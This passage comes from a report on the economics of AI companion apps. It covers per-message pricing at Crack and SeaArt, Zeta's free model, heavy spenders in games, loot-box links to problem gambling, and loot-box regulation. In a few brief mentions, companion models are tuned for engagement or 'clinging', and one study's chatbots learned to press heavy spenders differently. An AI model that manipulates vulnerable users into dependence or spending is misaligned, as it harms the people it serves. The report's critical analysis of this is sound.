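Naver also had a reason to offer the chats beyond selling messages, because they could bring readers back to its comics. In the week after one character's chatbot appeared, the people who talked to it read 97% more episodes of the original comic than in the week before, and revenue from the comic rose by 44%. There was no comparison group, and fans may have returned because of the publicity. Still, an operator that also earns money from the comic might accept a lower profit on conversation, or prefer a character who sends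 people back to the comic over one who keeps them chatting.

SeaArt, an AI image and character-chat service, charges more per message as the chat history grows. In *Bug or scam?* (2025), a post on the company's feedback board, a user complained that the price of a message to the same character had risen from 0.8 credits to 13, although the messages were all short and similar in length. A SeaArt employee explained that a longer history requires more computing. The user replied that the only way to clear the history was to delete messages one at a time.

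A sixteenfold increase is consistent with resending the whole conversation at every turn, so the price may simply have followed the cost. But it means that users with the longest relationships pay the most for each reply. If the operator marks up its computing costs by a percentage, it also earns more on each of those replies, which gives it a reason to delay offering shorter histories or an easy reset. However, users who see the price rise this steeply may stop. One complaint and its replies cannot show which effect is stronger, or whether SeaArt considered either.

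Charging for conversation is older than these apps. In 2023, CarynAI, a chatbot imitating the influencer Caryn Marjorie, charged $1 a minute, a price high enough that most people would notice it adding up.

### Heavy use without a price per message

The most useful comparison for Crack is Zeta, a character-chat app from the Korean company Scatter Lab. The two apps compete for young Korean users who want romance and adventure stories, but Zeta doesn't charge for ordinary messages. In Zeta's App Store listing, Scatter Lab advertises unlimited free chats and contrasts the app with others that charge for each conversation. Zeta does show advertisements, and it sells a $14.99 pass and a currency called "pieces".

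Zeta's users spend at least as much time on the app as Crack's do. In June 2025, they averaged 2 hours and 46 minutes a day, according to Mobile Index data in The Star's *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens*. Some had talked to a single character for more than 1,000 hours over eight months, or about four hours a day. Money Today's *Three hours a day, 100,000 won per month... Rytton restricts youth access* (2026), an article about Wrtn's planned limits for minors, gives Crack's average as "over two hours".

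| App | Main way of charging | Average daily use | Date and origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | Credits for messages, after a free allowance | Over 2 hours | September 2026, press report |
| Zeta | Free with ads, optional pass and currency | 2 hours 46 minutes | June 2025, Mobile Index |
| Character.AI | Free with ads, optional subscription | 80 minutes | Undated, company's chief executive |

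The Character.AI figure comes from The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, which also reports 20 million monthly users. The figure predates the company's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers. Character.AI is also partly metered. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes users' anger at changes that included more ads and limits on use.

People spend hours a day with companions that don't charge by the message, but the price may still affect how much they use them. Crack's users might spend three hours a day if every message were free, or only one if Wrtn had no reason to keep them paying. The price could discourage use while the app's design encourages it, and a comparison of averages can't separate these effects, which could cancel out.

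Other differences make the comparison even less certain. The figures come from different years and probably from different methods. An average may cover everyone who opened the app that month or only those who opened it that day. Most of Character.AI's users are outside Korea, and they may want something different from what a Korean teenager reading an interactive romance wants. Sacra describes only a small free allowance on Crack, but the app's store listing advertises unlimited free chat, so it is unclear how much of the two hours people pay for. Charging by the message may also drive away casual users, which would raise the average even if nobody talks for longer.

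Zeta's advertising also complicates the comparison, because longer conversations can bring in more ad revenue. Zeta and Crack may therefore encourage heavy use for similar reasons, even though only Crack's users pay for their messages. An ad-free app with a flat subscription would make a more informative comparison, but none of these three apps fits that description.

Zeta, whose messages are free, is also evidence against the assumption that operators that charge by the message will train hardest for engagement. Scatter Lab built its own small model, Spotlight, and keeps retraining it on users' choices. The app often offers two possible replies and asks the user to pick one. Zeta's product lead, Jung Ji-su, told The Korea Herald, in an article carried by The Star, that what matters is "whether the response feels emotionally engaging". The choices show which reply a user prefers at that moment,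 which may not be the reply that would keep them talking longest. Even so, this is a clearer account of training for engagement than anything Wrtn has disclosed.

Scatter Lab owns its model, which helps explain both facts. A small model makes free conversation cheaper to provide, and Scatter Lab can retrain it as it likes. Free conversation also produces a lot of data. Scatter Lab reported 2.3 billion "conversations" a month, which probably means messages. That would be about 1,900 to 2,600 per user, depending on whether the total includes Zeta's users in Japan. An operator that charged for each message might earn more from each user but collect fewer training examples.

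Zeta earns money even though its messages are free. According to Money Today, Crack ranked sixth and Zeta eighth by revenue among entertainment apps on Google Play in South Korea in August 2026. Among all non-game apps, they ranked 15th and 17th. These ranks don't show how far apart the two companies' total revenues are. They exclude Zeta's advertising income and Crack's sales on the web and on iPhones, which more than half of Crack's users have.

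### What small developers say about their incentives

Developers rarely discuss these incentives in public. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) is useful because its reporter interviewed four named developers of small companion or role-play apps. None of the prices it describes is per message.

Minh Luong, who built and later sold OpenCharacter, said that the aim was to "just maximise engagement" and that "all the incentives are there" to make people spend more time on such apps. His average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the app, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. But Luong was describing the industry's incentives in general and did not connect them to a particular way of charging. OpenCharacter also let people bring their own AI models, so models that Luong had not trained generated much of its characters' text.

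Noé Campo's Seewa AI gave users ten free messages a day and sold subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo said. This is nearly the opposite of maximizing engagement, at least for people who haven't paid. Free messages cost Campo money, and a user who runs out in the middle of a conversation has a reason to subscribe. Dennis Colley's HereHaven, a similar product, gave everyone unlimited free messages and gave subscribers longer replies.

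Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app with his wife, described the temptation as weakening safety measures rather than keeping users on the app longer. He said that someone who only wants money will "drop all guardrails", and he thought stronger age checks would drive users away. An operator can feel that pressure under any pricing model, since a user who leaves stops sending messages, seeing ads and paying for a subscription.

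Campo had also built a system that emailed people who had been silent for several days, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" This fits the incentives of a flat subscription, which rewards users' attachment more than the number of messages they send. The system also required no model training. Seewa AI had handled about 5,000 messages when Campo spoke to the Bureau, far fewer than the 62,000 examples in Chai's smallest training set, so an automated email was a much more practical way to bring people back than a reward model.

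## Spending data on heavy spenders in free-to-play games

Wrtn's average revenue per user can't show whether a few people pay for most of its conversations. Free-to-play games, which are free to download and earn money from in-game purchases, offer better evidence on this kind of question. Researchers have studied how unevenly players spend and who the heavy spenders are.

In *Heavy spenders in digital games*, Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19. Of these, 1,952 had played games that sell items, and 818 had bought something in the previous year. The 85 who spent the most, at least €400 each, accounted for 61.4% of the money spent. They made up 10% of those who paid and about 4% of those who played such games, though the paper's abstract describes them as 10% of players.

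Heavy spenders averaged €1,005 for the year, compared with €73 for other payers. One pupil reported spending €12,000, or 9% of the sample's total. Without that answer, heavy spenders would still account for 58% of spending.

Most of the heavy spenders were boys, and their average age was 15. About 14% of them scored above the threshold on a short test for gaming disorder, which asks about problems such as difficulty controlling one's play, compared with 4% of the other payers. The link between test scores and heavy spending remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and family affluence. A single survey can't show whether spending makes the disorder worse or people who can't control their play spend more. Most heavy spenders, 73 of the 85, scored below the threshold.

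Heavy spenders came from families about as affluent as those of other payers, averaging 9.6 against 9.7 on a 13-point scale based on things such as cars and holidays. The scale doesn't measure a child's own money, but heavy spenders spent a lot for their age group. They averaged €84 a month on games, while the median pupil who answered a question about money had €50 a month available.

The evidence on gambling is weaker. The researchers gave a gambling test only to the 103 payers who had gambled for money in the past year, and nobody had validated the German version. The 32 pupils who met its threshold were 4% of payers and accounted for 15% of spending. But if the pupil who reported €12,000 was among them, the other 31 accounted for only about 7% of spending excluding that €12,000.

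### How the Gini coefficient measures concentration

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a group spends. It is 0 if everyone spends the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group does all the spending. It equals the average difference in spending between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average spending per person.

Suppose four players spend $1, $1, $1 and $17, an average of $5. If we pick two players at random, allowing the same player to be picked twice, there is a three-in-eight chance that exactly one of them is the $17 spender. Their spending then differs by $16, and otherwise it doesn't differ. The average difference is therefore $6, and dividing that by twice the average spend, or $10, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.6.

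The coefficient depends on who is in the group. Adding four people who play for free raises it to 0.8, even though total spending stays the same.

Meschik and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.854 for the 818 payers, which is too high to fit their other figures. If 85 of 818 people account for 61.4% of spending, the coefficient cannot exceed about 0.84, however the rest of the money is divided. The paper's breakdown of pupils by amount spent suggests a figure nearer 0.7. The discrepancy may come from including players who paid nothing, which would raise the coefficient. The error matters because Meschik and colleagues compare 0.854 with 0.879 for gambling in Germany and suggest the two markets may have a similar structure.

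In the invented companion app with 90 light users and 10 heavy ones, the coefficient under per-message pricing is 0.67, and the clinging model raises it to 0.73. Under a flat subscription it is 0 with either model, because everyone pays the same.

### What payment records show

Purchase records don't rely on people remembering what they spent. *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (Kooti, Grbovic and colleagues, 2017) analyzed emailed receipts from 26 million Yahoo Mail users who bought things on Apple devices between March 2014 and June 2015. Among people who made in-app purchases, the top 1% accounted for 59% of the spending and the top 10% for 84%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.884. The totals imply that people in the top 1% spent an average of about $10,700 each over the 15 months. The data cover every kind of app, but nine of the ten apps that earned the most from in-app purchases were games.

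Heavy spending often came in bursts. More than two-thirds of the top 1% of spenders over the whole period were in the monthly top 1% for at most half of the months. People who made over 50 purchases in one app tended to start buying more at a time but less often after the first few purchases, and then to lose interest. Kooti and colleagues suggest that players moved from small packs of coins to large ones. Of the frequent buyers who left an app, 8.6% became frequent buyers in another, about twice the rate among users in general.

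*The Many Faces of Monetisation* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players of 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. It found that some games earned similar amounts from each paying player, while others depended on very few. The names of the four types below refer to the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20% of customers bring in 80% of sales. The dollar figures come from Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*, a web summary of the project.

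| Type of game | How players spend | Average spending by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Roughly equal amounts | $19 |
| Sub-Pareto | More evenly than 80/20 | $138 |
| Quasi-Pareto | Close to 80/20 | $660 |
| Hyper-Pareto | The top 1% provide about 38% of revenue | $1,700 |

Just under 12% of the games were hyper-Pareto. The more a game relied on its top 1% of players, the more those players tended to spend, and games that simulate casinos ranked highest. In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each.

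Selling in-app currency doesn't always make a company dependent on heavy spenders. Nearly half the players in the data bought things in uniform or sub-Pareto games, although those games took in less than 10% of the money. The records don't show why spending was uniform in one game and hyper-Pareto in another, or whether a player who spent $1,700 could afford it.

### What heavy spenders are paying for

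Data from inside a game can show more about why players spend. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) uses complete records for 2.5 million players of one mobile puzzle game. The game earned almost all of its revenue from loot boxes containing characters that help players win. Just 1.5% of players provided 90% of the revenue. That 1.5% is a share of all players, including those who never paid, so it is not directly comparable with the 1% of buyers in Kooti and colleagues' data.

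Game companies argue that people buy loot boxes to enjoy the game more, while critics argue that heavy spenders enjoy the gamble itself. Amano and Simonov tested these explanations using the fact that loot boxes randomly give similar players different characters. If players buy the boxes for the sake of the game, those who draw a strong character should then play more. Regular players did, but heavy spenders who already had fairly strong characters hardly changed how much they played.

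From these patterns, the economists estimated that usefulness in the game accounted for almost 90% of the value regular players got from loot boxes, while 97% of the value for heavy spenders came from the act of opening them. Opening a box also made players more inclined to open another, and this effect was about twice as strong for heavy spenders. However, the model treats any value that usefulness doesn't explain as enjoyment of the opening, so a player who wanted to complete a collection of favorite characters would look much like one who wanted to gamble.

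Records like these show precisely what people spent but little about their lives. Surveys can ask about income and addiction, but people may misremember their spending. Meschik and colleagues cite evidence that gamblers tend to underestimate what they spend and that heavier spenders misreport more. If gamers do the same, surveys make spending look more even than it is. Surveys also reach very few of the biggest spenders. The top 1% of the Austrian payers was about eight pupils, and the researchers discarded answers above €15,000 as implausible. In the most extreme game that Zendle and colleagues studied, the top 1% spent an average of more than $60,000 each, though over a longer period.

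Researchers can get both kinds of information by asking players for their records. Petrovskaya and Zendle (2023), in *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players*, collected spending and playing records from 295 people and measured their wellbeing. People who played games designed to drive spending had about the same wellbeing as people who played other games. But few of them had spent money, so the result provides little evidence about heavy spenders.

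### Whether heavy spenders are rich or unwell

*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021) combined existing surveys covering 7,767 loot box buyers to find out whether games earn most of their money from wealthy enthusiasts or from people who can't stop, which would be more worrying. The top 5%, who spent over $100 a month, provided half of the revenue. Spending correlated at 0.34 with problem gambling (gambling that disrupts a person's life) but at only 0.02 with earnings. The paper concludes that developers profit disproportionately from people at moderate or high risk of gambling problems, not from high earners.

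Other surveys have found that income matters too. Garrett, Sauer and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed data from 1,049 people in three countries and found that people with higher incomes or more severe gambling symptoms tended to spend more on loot boxes. PsyPost's *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* describes a survey in which buyers were more likely than non-buyers to earn an upper-middle-class income. Over half of the buyers were also at moderate or higher risk of problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of non-buyers.

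The same bill is also a heavier burden on someone with less money. *Loot box engagement* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2022), a study of 16,000 British gamers, found that lower earners spent a larger share of their earnings on loot boxes. Similarly, Meschik and colleagues note that the Austrian pupils from poorer families spent about as much as those from richer ones, so they had less left to absorb the loss.

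It is less clear whether heavy spenders feel worse in general. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (2022), people who paid for loot boxes scored about twice as high on problem gambling as players who didn't, but their average wellbeing was almost identical. Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, using the share of disposable income each person spent on loot boxes. They estimated that someone who spent all of it was twice as likely to be in extreme distress as someone who spent none.

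Only about 0.3% of participants spent that much, and 1.4% spent at least half. When Drummond and colleagues took gambling problems into account, the estimated increase in risk fell from 102% to 67% and was no longer statistically significant. In a second dataset, from China, they found no link between distress and the share of income spent. That survey used a shorter test of distress, so the difference in results could come from the country or the test.

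Another approach is to compare what people spend with what they planned to spend. In a survey that accompanied an experiment, *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) found that 20% of the participants surveyed had ever spent more on loot boxes than they had planned. People who gambled more were more likely to have done so. The 90 participants who had bought loot boxes in the past year spent a median of £20 a month and an average of over £45, because a small group spent far more than the rest. Exceeding a budget is better evidence of a problem than a large total, which the person may have intended, though doing it once is not compulsive use.

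On balance, signs of addiction distinguish heavy spenders from other players better than wealth does, though neither trait is found in most heavy spenders. Among the Austrian pupils, those above the threshold for gaming disorder accounted for only 10% of spending, though that was about twice their share of payers.

### The link with gambling, and three explanations for it

In their first large survey, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), Zendle and Cairns questioned 7,422 gamers recruited through Reddit. They divided the gamers into four groups by the severity of their gambling problems and compared what each group spent. The groupings accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending (effect size 0.054), but only about 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game purchases (0.004).

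The people in that survey knew it was about loot boxes and gambling, and those with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to answer. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) surveyed 1,172 Americans about gamers' spending in general and excluded anyone who guessed the survey's purpose. The effect size for loot boxes was almost the same as in the earlier survey, at 0.051. Problem gamblers had spent an average of $38 on loot boxes in the past month, and people without gambling problems $11. But the effect size for other purchases was 0.025, about half that for loot boxes, whereas in the earlier survey it was less than a tenth.

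An effect of 0.05 leaves about 95% of the variation in spending unexplained. But *Beyond loot boxes* notes that researchers often treat effects above 0.04 as large enough to matter clinically, and that studies of loot boxes have repeatedly found effects above that level.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* (Zendle, 2019), a study of the game *Heroes of the Storm*, gives three possible explanations for the link. Loot boxes might cause gambling problems. Their resemblance to gambling might attract people who already have such problems. Or problem gamblers might have trouble controlling all their spending in games, including on loot boxes. *Beyond loot boxes* adds a broader version of the third explanation, in which something else about a person or their circumstances leads to both behaviors.

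Studies that follow people over time can show which behavior came first. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 review, found five such studies of adolescents. In all five, early exposure to things such as loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Among the studies of adults, two found an effect and two found none.

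*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) followed a small sample of 126 Canadians aged 19 to 25 for six months. At the start, 83 of them did not gamble. According to *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026), spending on loot boxes predicted who later took up gambling and how much they spent on it.

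These results somewhat support the first explanation, but they don't rule out the others. An impulsive person might discover loot boxes at 14 and sports betting at 19 without one leading to the other. The explanations can also all be true, each for different people.

### What carries over to companion AI

Companion apps that charge by the message bill customers much as these games do. In both, customers make small, repeated purchases through an in-app currency, and their monthly spending isn't necessarily capped. Companies can see from their records which customers pay the most. But the products differ in ways that affect how much a heavy spender can pay and how much of that money the company keeps.

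A game can sell the same virtual sword a million times at almost no extra cost, whereas a companion operator pays for the computing behind every reply. In the invented example, a heavy user who pays $60 a month costs the operator $24. A game that sold $60 worth of swords would keep nearly all of what remained after payment fees and app store commissions. Each dollar from a heavy spender is therefore worth less to a companion operator than to a game, although the gap narrows as computing gets cheaper.

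The time it takes to send messages also limits how much a user can spend on them. In the most extreme game that Zendle and colleagues studied, top players spent $66,285, or $106 a day. At 2 cents a message, $106 would buy about 5,300 messages, which would take 44 hours to send at two a minute. For users to spend that much in a day, a companion operator would have to charge far more per message or sell things that take no time to use, such as gifts, images or the bets that Crack briefly offered.

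Time limits how concentrated spending on messages can become. At OpenCharacter, the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the app and the top 1% spent three to four hours, so the top 1% accounted for 6% to 8% of total time on the app. If the app had charged everyone the same rate for their time, that group would have provided the same share of revenue, far below the 38% in hyper-Pareto games. A free daily allowance would raise the share because light users would pay little or nothing. This estimate relies on one developer's account of a small app.

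The research on loot boxes transfers less easily, since a message has no random prize. Zendle and Cairns's first survey suggests that removing the element of chance would remove most of the link with problem gambling, while their second suggests that about half of it would remain. Paying to regenerate a disappointing reply is closer to buying a loot box, because the user pays for another chance at a better one. The link Meschik and colleagues found between heavy spending and gaming disorder may not depend on chance, since they counted all in-game purchases together. But they can't confirm this because they didn't analyze loot boxes separately.

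Heavy users of a companion may also differ from heavy spenders in games. They may be lonely, as heavier users of ChatGPT tended to be in Fang and colleagues' trial, and have no interest in gambling. Researchers who copied the loot box studies and asked companion users only about gambling could miss most of the people at risk. They would need to ask about loneliness, dependence on the companion, and whether people could afford what they spent.

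In Amano and Simonov's simulations, making a puzzle game harder earned more from heavy spenders but lost many regular players, and the existing difficulty balanced the two well. A companion that clings to everyone might likewise drive away light users. But this risk may restrain operators less in companion apps, because a companion that treated users differently, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to do, could press heavy spenders without annoying anyone else.

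This report has no figure for the share of revenue that comes from the top 1% and top 10% of paying users in a companion app that charges by the message. The share can't be calculated from Sacra's average for Wrtn's story apps or from Chai's conversation logs. An operator could calculate it from its payment records in an afternoon, but it would have to survey the heavy spenders to learn how many had tried to cut back.

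## Loot box regulation and how sellers responded

Governments have restricted loot boxes in various ways since 2012, and the results show what companies do when a profitable way of selling becomes illegal or has to carry a warning. The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing* cites an S&P estimate that chance-based sales earned game companies about $23 billion worldwide in one year. A rule against per-message pricing would give companion operators similar reasons to look for a way around it.

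### Bans

Belgium's loot box ban is the best studied. In 2018, the country's Gaming Commission decided that existing gambling law covered paid loot boxes, so companies selling them without a gambling license were breaking the law. The Commission threatened to prosecute companies that didn't comply, as the legal researcher Leon Xiao explains in *Breaking Ban*. Fines can reach €800,000, according to Meschik and colleagues. Some well-known companies obeyed. Electronic Arts stopped selling Belgians the currency that buys player packs in its FIFA football games, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games from the country.

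Most mobile game sellers kept selling loot boxes in Belgium despite the ban. Xiao (2023), in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, reports that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them for real money. That is close to the share in Britain, where loot boxes are legal and where Xiao and two colleagues found them in 77 of the top 100 games in 2021. The Belgian count includes only games still on sale there, so it can't show how many left because of the ban.

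A high maximum fine does little to deter companies that don't expect to pay it. If a seller thinks it has a 1% chance of being fined €800,000 in a given year, the expected cost is €8,000, which the seller of a top-grossing game can easily afford. Small foreign developers may not have known about the Belgian rule.

Belgium's justice minister accepted Xiao's findings in 2022. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a page that tracks the influence of this research, reports that the Gaming Commission admitted in December 2024 that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce". The commission concluded that banning paid random items was not desirable. The page also reports that a month later, a court in Antwerp held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal in Belgium. The court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled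 before it ruled.

The Dutch regulator also used existing gambling law to fine EA over its FIFA packs. The country's highest administrative court overturned the fine in March 2022 because it considered opening packs part of a larger game of skill, not a game of chance in its own right. Park, Denoo and colleagues (2023), in *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees*, note that this arguably made all loot boxes legal under Dutch gambling law. The Netherlands now plans a ban, according to Meschik and colleagues, which would avoid the question of whether opening packs is a game in its own right.

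A Brazilian child-protection law that took effect in March 2026 bans the sale of loot boxes to minors. A seller can comply by removing loot boxes for everyone, checking ages, or declaring the whole game adults-only. The last option costs the seller little and leaves the product unchanged, but it does little to stop teenagers who lie about their age unless the company checks.

Japan's restriction was much narrower. In May 2012, its Consumer Affairs Agency announced that an existing rule on prizes prohibited "complete gacha", in which players who collected a full set of randomly drawn items won a rare one. If a set has five equally likely cards, completing it takes 11.4 draws on average, and five of those go toward the last card. Players therefore spend the most when they are closest to finishing, and stopping then means giving up the prize. Real sets often had rarer cards, which made the last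 one even harder to get.

The main Japanese companies dropped complete gacha within weeks but kept ordinary gacha, which the agency had not prohibited. They also used other designs, such as "box gacha", in which players draw from a box with fixed contents. Each item leaves the box when someone draws it, so a player who keeps paying will eventually get the prize. "Step-up gacha" offers better odds or extra items on each successive purchase. In 2016, after players of *Granblue Fantasy* complained about how rarely a popular character appeared, its developer let them choose a character after 300 draws, which cost 90,000 yen (about $800 at the time).

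Such a ceiling protects players from the worst luck. If a character has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, about 5% of players would still not have it after 300 draws without a ceiling. But a ceiling also gives someone who has already paid for 250 draws a strong reason to buy 50 more. Complete gacha created the same pressure near the end of a set, although with a ceiling the player knows the maximum cost.

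### Disclosure of odds

Disclosure rules let companies sell loot boxes as long as they publish the chance of getting each item. China has required companies to publish these odds since May 2017. Xiao and three colleagues checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China in 2020 and found loot boxes in 91 of them. Of those, 87 published odds somewhere, but only five showed them automatically on the purchase screen. In the other 82, players had to open another page or find the odds on a website.

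Disclosure was still more common under a legal requirement than under Apple's rule alone. Apple requires games in its App Store to disclose odds, but the 2021 study of British games found that only 64% of those with loot boxes did so, compared with 96% in China. The two studies covered different years and somewhat different games, but the gap is large enough that the law probably explains some of it.

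In one of the clearest examples of relabeling, Blizzard responded to Chinese rules in 2017 by ending direct sales of loot boxes to *Overwatch* players in China. Instead, it sold them a small amount of in-game currency and included the boxes as a gift. Players paid for much the same thing as before, but officially they were buying the currency.

South Korea relied on an industry code until players of *MapleStory* protested. In this online role-playing game, made by Nexon, players paid to add random bonuses to their characters' equipment. Park and colleagues estimated that fully upgrading one piece cost at least 1 million won (about $800). A character wears 25 pieces, so a complete set would cost over $20,000. Nexon had never published the odds, and players had spent years estimating them by pooling their results.

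In February 2021, Nexon announced in an update that the possible bonuses would have equal odds, which implied that they hadn't before. Players paid for trucks to drive around displaying their complaints, because the pandemic prevented large gatherings. They also held political rallies, and as many as 400,000 stopped playing, according to unverified estimates. Park and colleagues credit the protests with leading to a law that has required companies to publish loot box odds since March 22, 2024.

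Korea's Fair Trade Commission had fined Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $9 million) two months earlier over "cubes", another paid item, which rerolled the bonuses on equipment. It found that Nexon had secretly lowered the odds of the most desirable results and set the odds of some combinations to zero. The fine was for past deception and didn't depend on the new law. Nexon stopped selling cubes for cash the same month and let players use currency earned in the game for rerolls. Since August 2025, players have also been able to sue for up to three times their losses when a company deliberately misstates its odds.

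The affair shows why published odds are useful even to players who never read them. Suppose a company advertises a 1% chance and secretly makes it 0.5%. A player who opens 100 boxes and wins nothing can't conclude that the company lied, because that would happen 37% of the time at the advertised odds. But players who pool the results of 10,000 openings would find about 50 prizes instead of the expected 100. Published odds let experienced players check for cheating, and everyone else benefits if the company expects those checks.

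A similar rule would probably be hard to apply to a companion's replies. An operator can't publish the odds that a reply will be good, because users want different things. It could publish the share of replies that users regenerate, but a low figure might mean either that the replies are good or that users don't want to pay for another.

### Age ratings and industry codes

Since September 2024, Australia has given new games with paid loot boxes a rating of at least M, which means they are not recommended for players under 15. The rating is only advice, so shops can still sell these games to younger children.

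Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), which rates games across much of Europe, made a larger change in June 2026, when it began rating games that sell paid random items 16 or higher. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, reports that *EA Sports FC*, the successor to FIFA, moved from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16 as a result. Parents can use the rating to decide what to buy, and can set a console to block games rated above a certain age. The game still sells its card packs, so EA loses money only if the rating deters people.

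The British government decided in 2022 that loot boxes were not gambling under existing law. It had found an association between loot boxes and gambling-related harm but had not established that one caused the other. Instead of legislating, it asked the industry to improve its protections. The industry published guidance in July 2023, including a principle that children should not be able to buy loot boxes without a parent's consent. When Xiao checked leading iPhone games after the one-year implementation period, most still lacked an upfront notice that they contained loot boxes.

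The government has since published its own evaluation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). Researchers surveyed more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children, and 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes. Parental controls were widely available and most parents knew about them, but a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of what a loot box was. The government concluded that the protections had "not been fully effective". The 45% figure can't show whether the guidance had any effect, because the announcement gives no comparable figure from before 2023, and some of the children may have bought loot boxes before then.

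The government is again relying on industry action. On December 4, 2026, it announced a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of risk, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. Ukie, the industry's trade body, has agreed to get companies to carry it out. The detailed plan is due in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress is slow (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*). The monitoring requirement may matter most, since it would give the government evidence of compliance without a two-year wait for another study.

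### Courts and consumer law

In Austria, consumers have sued sellers of loot boxes, and Meschik and colleagues, writing in August 2026, count three rulings in the consumers' favor. The courts found that the loot boxes met the legal definition of gambling, so the sellers needed a license. The Belgian regulator took a similar position and the Dutch court took the opposite one, although many of the same products are on sale in all three countries.

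Private lawsuits affect a seller's incentives differently from fines because a customer who has spent €10,000 has more reason to sue than one who has spent €20. If courts regularly ordered refunds, sellers would face the most risk from their heaviest spenders, who also bring in much of their income. But other courts could reason as the Dutch court did, and a few judgments don't oblige every seller to stop selling loot boxes.

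No US federal or state statute expressly classes loot boxes as gambling (Hoppe, 2026, *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used its powers over deceptive and unfair practices. In January 2025, it announced a $20 million settlement with Cognosphere, the company behind the American version of *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game that sells random draws of characters.

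Players of *Genshin Impact* used money to buy one currency, converted it into a second, and exchanged that for the items needed to open a loot box. The FTC alleged that this system misled players about what they were spending and that Cognosphere misrepresented the odds of winning. Under the settlement, the company must disclose its odds and exchange rates, and may not sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. If it sells them for in-game currency, it must also let players buy them directly with real money.

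The settlement binds only one company, but its terms on currency are relevant to companion apps. A player who can pay in dollars sees the price of a draw when buying it. The equivalent for a companion app would be a button that sends a message for 2 cents instead of one coin.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would cover more than games, contains some of the broadest rules now under discussion. In November 2025, the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a resolution asking that the act address loot boxes, in-app currencies, addictive design and dark patterns, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The European Commission published its proposal on November 11, 2026. Parliament and the member states can still change it.

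The proposal calls loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs "paid-for variable reward systems". According to Petrov, the rules would be much stricter for games aimed at minors and for any player the company is reasonably certain is under 18.

| What the company sells | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes and other paid random rewards | Allowed, with published odds and a way to switch them off | Banned |
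| Items that help players win or progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Paid in-app currency | Allowed, with prices also shown in real money | Off unless a parent approves |

Adults could also turn off features designed to encourage compulsive use, such as streaks and unprompted notifications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the rule would cover features whose tendency to encourage such use was reasonably foreseeable, even if they were not designed for that purpose.

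The currency rule requires sellers to calculate prices without counting bulk bonuses. Suppose a companion app sells 2,500 coins for €50 and adds 500 more as a bonus for buying a large pack. If a reply costs three coins, the user pays 5 cents for it, because €50 bought 3,000 coins. The app would still have to show 6 cents. This slightly overstates what the user pays, but it prevents a company from making each purchase look cheaper with a discount that only bulk buyers get.

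The rule would probably apply to companion apps too, because EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as a duty on traders who price things in paid virtual currency, not only on game companies. The proposal's general ban on deceptive design would cover every trader with an online interface. Neither provision would limit how much an operator could charge for a message or how many messages it could sell.

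Card draws like those in the companion app Linky look like paid random rewards, and so do the bets that Crack briefly offered. It is less clear whether the loot box rules would cover ordinary paid messages, because treating every generated reply as a random reward would bring most paid AI services under a rule meant for prize wheels.

The proposal's effect also depends on which games count as aimed at minors. It would allow age ratings as evidence, and games industry trade bodies read it as covering everything rated below PEGI 18. Petrov points out that if they are right, a game rated 16 couldn't sell loot boxes, even though the new PEGI rules give games that sell them a rating of at least 16. A company that wanted to keep loot boxes would need a rating of 18, even for a football game.

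The proposed act would apply 12 months after it came into force. In the largest cross-border cases, the European Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that could mean a fine of €60 million, which would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business than Belgium's maximum of €800,000.

In September 2026, without waiting for the EU's Digital Fairness Act, national consumer authorities in Europe began coordinated action against several companies, including King and Supercell, over how they sell in-app currency, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026).

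### The industry's case and the replies to it

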